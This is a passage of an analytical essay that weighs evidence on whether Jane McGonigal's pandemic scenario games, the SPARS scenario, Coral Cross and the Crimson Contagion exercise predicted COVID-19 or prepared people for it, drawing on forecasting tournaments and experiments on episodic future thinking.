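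Much of this closely resembles 2020 and 2021, but there are clear misses. SPARS is most dangerous to children, whereas COVID-19 was most dangerous to the old. In the scenario, health workers protest because the first vaccine priority list leaves them out. Republicans are among the most vaccinated groups, but in the real pandemic they were among the more reluctant. The chapters on the response to the outbreak contain no disputes over masks, school closures or stay-at-home orders.

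Schoch-Spana and colleagues wrote all this without a crowd of players. They picked the years first, then chose two trends, access to information technology and social fragmentation, and used them to sketch four possible worlds. They set the story in the world where people are highly connected and mostly listen to those who agree with them. They based the details on past medical crises, news reports and academic research. Like Cascio, they said they were not trying to predict anything.

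SPARS had an easier task than Superstruct's players, because by 2017 it could draw on swine flu, Ebola, a measles outbreak and a decade of social media. The subjects that McGonigal says her players raised, such as quarantine-breaking, discomfort with masks and mothers without childcare, are largely missing from the response in SPARS. So a narrower version of the reply still stands, which is that ordinary people notice problems in daily life that specialists in medical communication leave out. But anyone can check SPARS line by line against what happened, because the whole text dates from 2017, while there is still no published count for the players.

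### What research has found about scenarios and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether thinking through scenarios makes people better forecasters. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had specialists work through scenarios for the future of Canada or Japan and then estimate how likely each was. The exercise led them to give too much probability to too many outcomes, so their estimates for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters.

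A likely reason is that detail makes a story easier to picture, and people take that ease as a sign of probability. But each added detail can only make the whole story less probable. If three features of ReDS (a bacterial cause, a tropical centre and collapsing insurers) are added to the 31% chance of a pandemic, and each has a generous 50% chance, independent of the others, the chance of the whole story is 0.31 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 4%. Tetlock's result suggests that players who spent six weeks in Superstruct's 2019 might have ended up overestimating the chances of all five superthreats, though nobody appears to have asked them for probabilities before and after the game.

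Forecasting tournaments instead score people on many questions. Between 2011 and 2015 a US intelligence research agency, IARPA, had teams compete to estimate probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions. The organisers used Brier scores, where lower is better. In their simplest form, these square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A person who gave a pandemic a 31% chance would score 0.48 if it came and 0.10 if it did not. One score is weak evidence of skill, but some people did consistently better than others over hundreds of questions. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by finding those people, training them and combining their estimates.

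Superstruct produced nothing anyone could score this way. The tournaments also do not show that skilled forecasters would have seen COVID-19 coming from 2008. Most of their questions closed within about a year, and forecasting a rare event eleven years ahead is much harder.

In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "A Better Crystal Ball", J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the two methods. Planners would write several scenarios, identify early events that would suggest the world was heading towards each one, and ask forecasters how likely those events were. Superstruct could have been a good source of questions for forecasters. For example, a player's remark about worship might have become a question about what share of churchgoers would attend services during the next official quarantine. The answers could have been stored until that quarantine happened.

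Forecasters whose predictions are scored can also fail to imagine what is coming. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, checked the early results of a tournament it had run in 2022. Forecasters with excellent records had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Scenario writers have long complained that forecasters dismiss what they find hard to picture, and this looks like an example. A scenario exercise might have raised those estimates, but on Tetlock's evidence it would probably also have raised the estimates for many things that never happened.

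## Whether imagining a pandemic beforehand prepared people for one

Scenarios might still be worth running even if they make nobody a better forecaster. A fire drill doesn't predict when a building will burn, but people who have practised leaving it should get out faster. McGonigal's claim about preparedness is similar. At its strongest, it is that people who have imagined a crisis in detail notice it sooner, panic less and start adapting while others still refuse to believe it. In *Imaginable*, McGonigal describes the 2020s as a time of what Toffler called "future shock", when change comes so fast that people's old ways of coping stop working. If the games softened that shock, it matters little that the disease they imagined, ReDS, was the wrong one.

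### What former players told McGonigal

McGonigal told Ferriss that former players began writing to her in early January 2020, when few people outside China expected the outbreak to affect them. Some wrote that they had kept pandemics in mind since the game. Others wrote later in the year that they had felt less shock, anxiety and depression than their friends and relatives. Samuel quotes one player who had "already worked through the panic and anxiety" ten years earlier and another who wrote, "Time to start social distancing!" McGonigal said she had spent two years studying participants and found that they suffered less in the real crisis. She thought the game had mainly helped them emotionally, more than it had helped them avoid infection.

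Her explanation relies on episodic future thinking, picturing oneself living through a specific future event. *Putting prospection into practice*, a paper on research methods, contrasts it with semantic future thinking, which is knowing facts about the future. Knowing that France will host a rugby World Cup is semantic, while imagining the trip to watch it is episodic. The basic exercise in McGonigal's games was a five-minute journal entry from the future. Players described what was different that day and how they felt, as if it had already happened, so that they would remember it as something like an experience.

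McGonigal compares imagining a crisis beforehand to exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear in safe conditions. She says that when the real crisis comes, former players first feel recognition instead of shock, and that having seen it coming makes them feel clever and capable, and so readier to act.

Players also ask who will need help and how their own strengths could be useful. McGonigal calls the result "learned helpfulness", a play on "learned helplessness", which is psychologists' term for giving up after repeatedly having no control over events. She described the exercise to Behavioral Scientist as "pre-imagining being of service".

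The emails are weak evidence that the games prepared people for the pandemic. McGonigal gave neither Ferriss nor Samuel a count of them. More than 26,000 people registered for the two games, so if one in 200 had written to her, she would have received about 130 messages. That many would be impressive, but they would not show how the other players coped. Players who had forgotten the game, or who panicked like everyone else, had no reason to write to her, unlike those who remembered it and thought it had helped them.

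Fast Company Middle East reports that McGonigal's inbox that January was also full of messages from Silicon Valley executives, officials and nonprofit leaders, all asking whether she had once simulated a respiratory pandemic. Those messages show that people remembered the simulation, but not that it had prepared them for a pandemic.

The players who did write were comparing themselves with friends and family, and people often make such comparisons in their own favour. In *The transmission game*, an online experiment with an infection-like process, participants in every condition thought their own risk was lower than the average participant's. Many people who never played Superstruct or EVOKE would probably also have said they were coping better than those around them. The players were also unusual, since people who volunteer for a game about global catastrophe probably follow news of outbreaks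 anyway.

The January emails could be better evidence than the rest, because emails are dated. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, so a message about social distancing from the first week of the month would show alertness. But neither interview gives the dates of the messages it quotes. The same players' reactions to earlier alarms would also matter. Between 2009 and 2019 the World Health Organization declared five international health emergencies, over swine flu, polio, Zika and two Ebola outbreaks. Someone in California who started social distancing after every alarm would have been early for COVID-19 but needlessly cautious on most of the other occasions.

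### What a fair test would have needed

For a fair test, the organisers could have randomly assigned players at sign-up to ReDS or to another superthreat, such as Outlaw Planet, so that both groups contained the kind of person who joins these games. In early 2020, researchers who did not know which group each player had been in would have asked everyone when they first cut down on seeing people and what they had bought by then. A standard questionnaire could have measured anxiety.

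Suppose the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, 0.2 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group would be about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

If they could reach only one player in ten after a decade, they would have had to start with around 3,900 in each group, or 7,800 altogether. Superstruct was slightly too small for this, but EVOKE was large enough.

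Superstruct's players chose their own superthreats, so comparing the ReDS group with the others now would not separate the game's effect from whatever had drawn people to a disease. That comparison would still be more informative than the emails. McGonigal's 150 interviews in 2021 covered fewer than 1% of registered players. She did not tell Carroll how she had picked them or whether she had also questioned people who never played. Players were also describing the previous year to the game's designer, which might have encouraged them to speak kindly of the game.

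### What the World Bank measured

A firm called the Natoma Group carried out an independent evaluation of EVOKE in 2010, and the World Bank published preliminary findings that summer. The evaluators received just over 500 survey responses, equal to about 3% of registered players or 11% of active ones. They also interviewed 15 people, four of whom had helped run the game.

Respondents reported that EVOKE had strong effects on developing new ideas about global and local problems, and on learning about possible solutions, sustainability and people in other countries. They rated its effects on building a network and gaining self-confidence as weaker. The confidence result fits slightly less well with McGonigal's view that confidence is one of the main things players take away.

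In the bank's separate figures for some African players, 21 of 35 respondents said the game had a strong effect on thinking "big thoughts about the future", seven said moderate, five slight and two none. Their answers about picturing themselves starting something new were nearly identical. The players were giving opinions of a game they had just finished, and there was no earlier measurement or comparison group. The bank's objectives for EVOKE concerned creativity, teamwork and social enterprise, and the published results don't cover readiness for an epidemic.

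### Experiments on imagining the future

Psychologists have tested episodic future thinking much more carefully, though usually for its effect on choices about money. In a typical experiment, some participants imagine specific events in their own future while others do a different task. Everyone then chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later, such as €5 today or €10 in two months.

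*Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, 2021) combined 58 such studies with 3,882 participants. Imagining the future made people more patient by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who had imagined the future was more patient than about 67% of those who had not.

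Some of the detailed results support McGonigal. The effect was 0.55 in studies where the comparison group also thought about the future, but only as facts, so picturing an episode seems to add something. Effects were also larger when people imagined more vividly. McGonigal appears to have the brain anatomy backwards, though. She told Samuel that thinking about future facts is the kind that depends mostly on the hippocampus, but Rösch and colleagues note that patients with damage to the brain region containing the hippocampus have severe difficulty imagining future episodes.

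Imagining positive events increased patience, with an effect of 0.52. For negative events the estimate was −0.18, meaning slightly less patience, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be a moderate benefit or a large harm. Health choices, which are closer to pandemic behaviour than choices about money, improved by 0.39 overall. Most of that improvement came from groups prone to impulsive choices, such as people with obesity or alcohol problems. For everyone else the effect was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. None of the choices concerned disasters, and the analysis did not estimate whether an effect can last for years.

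Experiments during COVID-19 came closer to McGonigal's subject. *Risks, real and imagined* (Bulley and Schacter, 2021) discusses one in which participants imagined catching the virus in a personal setting, such as a dinner where a guest starts to cough. Imagining this led older adults to rate the risk higher and look for more information about it. *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception* (Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people imagined a COVID-19 scenario, estimated the risk in their area and then saw the real figure. Those who had underestimated the risk became less willing to do risky things, and imagining the scenario first strengthened this effect. The change was still detectable one to three weeks later, a long time for an online experiment but very short compared with a decade.

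Some evidence also supports learned helpfulness. *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults' episodic simulation* describes experiments by Ryan and colleagues early in the pandemic, in which participants read about people in trouble. Imagining themselves helping made younger and older adults more willing to help, including with problems caused by COVID-19. The researchers measured what people said they would do. Participants were less willing to help in the COVID-19 situations than in everyday ones.

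These experiments mostly show that people take a danger more seriously once they have pictured it, possibly because picturing it upsets them. None shows that imagining a pandemic makes people calmer. For *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, Polish researchers had some volunteers write down three bad consequences of each of several risky situations while others did arithmetic. Across the study's experiments, negative feelings and stress helped explain why vivid images of harm went with a higher sense of risk. People may therefore need one kind of exercise to act sooner and another to panic less. McGonigal could reply that her players had already worked through their distress years before the pandemic, but nobody has tested that over such a long gap.

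Games about disease can also backfire. *The transmission game* avoided any mention of a pandemic, partly because earlier studies had found that some interventions made people less careful outside the laboratory. In *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination*, Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2026) told people how much protection they were likely to have against COVID-19. This feedback was for a decision people faced at the time and involved no game or rehearsal.

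### Coral Cross

In 2009, a group of designers tried to prepare the public for a pandemic with a game much like Superstruct, but a real pandemic arrived before they could launch it. Stuart Candy, a futurist who had been one of Superstruct's guides, describes the project in *When reality outruns imagination* (2020).

It began in Honolulu's Chinatown, which the authorities had burned during an outbreak of bubonic plague in 1900. In October 2007 Candy and a colleague, Jake Dunagan, filled its streets with traces of an imaginary 2016 flu epidemic, including missing-person notices, evacuation posters and a bronze memorial plaque. In the outline Candy posted at the time, the National Guard quarantines the district and a third of the patients sent to the island of Molokai die.

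Hawaii's health department saw the project and asked whether something similar could help prepare the population. It obtained a CDC grant about a year later, while Candy was working on Superstruct. The designers proposed an online game set during a flu pandemic in 2012, with objects from that future placed around Hawaii. Players would join a fictional volunteer relief organisation called Coral Cross. The team worried most that players might not grasp what it was like to catch a deadly disease from a doorknob, because almost nobody under 45 could remember a pandemic.

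In April 2009 Candy was filming a fictional press conference about the game's imaginary pandemic when a colleague texted "Oink", with a link to a report of swine flu in Mexico and California. Within days the outbreak was on front pages around the world. The health department at first wanted to carry on as planned, but the designers persuaded it that running a game about an imaginary pandemic during a real one would be irresponsible.

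They rebuilt Coral Cross around H1N1 and launched it some weeks later. Players earned "vigilance" by answering medical quizzes, which the team wrote with CDC guidance, and debated who should get a vaccine first. Candy says that both agencies were very pleased with it and that many players were impressively engaged, but gives no figures for what players learned or did. The new version was closer to a public information campaign than a rehearsal, so it cannot show whether the original idea would have worked.

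H1N1 turned out to be mild, and Candy wondered whether people who had been told to worry about it were less prepared after living through what felt like an ordinary flu season. In 2020 Candy concluded that preparedness "is not a one-shot proposition" and that societies need to practise foresight as a habit. This weakens the claim that a few weeks of play in 2008 or 2010 protected people in 2020, especially as H1N1 had been a false alarm in between.

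### Crimson Contagion

Government exercises put the decision-makers themselves through a scenario. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran one called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019, ending with a four-day exercise for federal, state and local officials, companies and charities. The City of Chicago (2019) lists the disease as H7N9, a bird flu that spreads steadily between people in this scenario. Tourists bring it back from China, and the planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

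HHS set out the problems in *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*. The federal government did not have enough money available for a severe pandemic, and nobody was sure whether states could redirect existing federal grants. Two national plans did not explain how the government should be organised when HHS was in charge. States struggled to request supplies because there was no standard way to do so.

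The officials had practised for a different virus but still found real weaknesses. In early 2020 the vice president replaced the health secretary as head of the federal response, and the emergency management agency then took over much of the work. Congress did not approve emergency money until March. This is good evidence that a scenario can be useful even if it doesn't predict events accurately.

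But finding the weaknesses did not fix them. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) from HHS is dated October, and the final *After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. The White House pointed to a September 2019 order to improve flu vaccines and the extra funding it had sought for pandemic threats. Even a determined government could not have done everything in five months, but it should have been able to decide who was in charge.

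### Whether public games create demand for action

McGonigal is partly right that officials in such exercises lack the authority to act. HHS's final report begins with legal powers and funding, most of which only Congress can change. But the administration could have settled the chain of command and the forms for requesting supplies on its own.

The secrecy of the HHS findings gives some support to McGonigal's idea that public rehearsal creates demand for action. HHS marked its draft "do not distribute", so voters could not press for fixes to problems they didn't know about. Coral Cross also began with a public scenario that caught officials' attention, although they paid for another game.

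After H1N1, the federal government never fully replaced the protective masks it had handed out from the national stockpile, even though living through a pandemic ought to create far more demand for preparation than imagining one, since everybody takes part. In an April 2022 interview with McGonigal, after two years of COVID-19, Samuel pointed out that Congress was still not spending nearly enough to prevent the next pandemic. McGonigal might answer that people exhausted by a real disaster want to forget it, whereas her players come away "strangely optimistic". She would need evidence that former players had lobbied, voted or campaigned differently to show that this optimism turns into political pressure, but the emails she describes are about how they felt and what they noticed.
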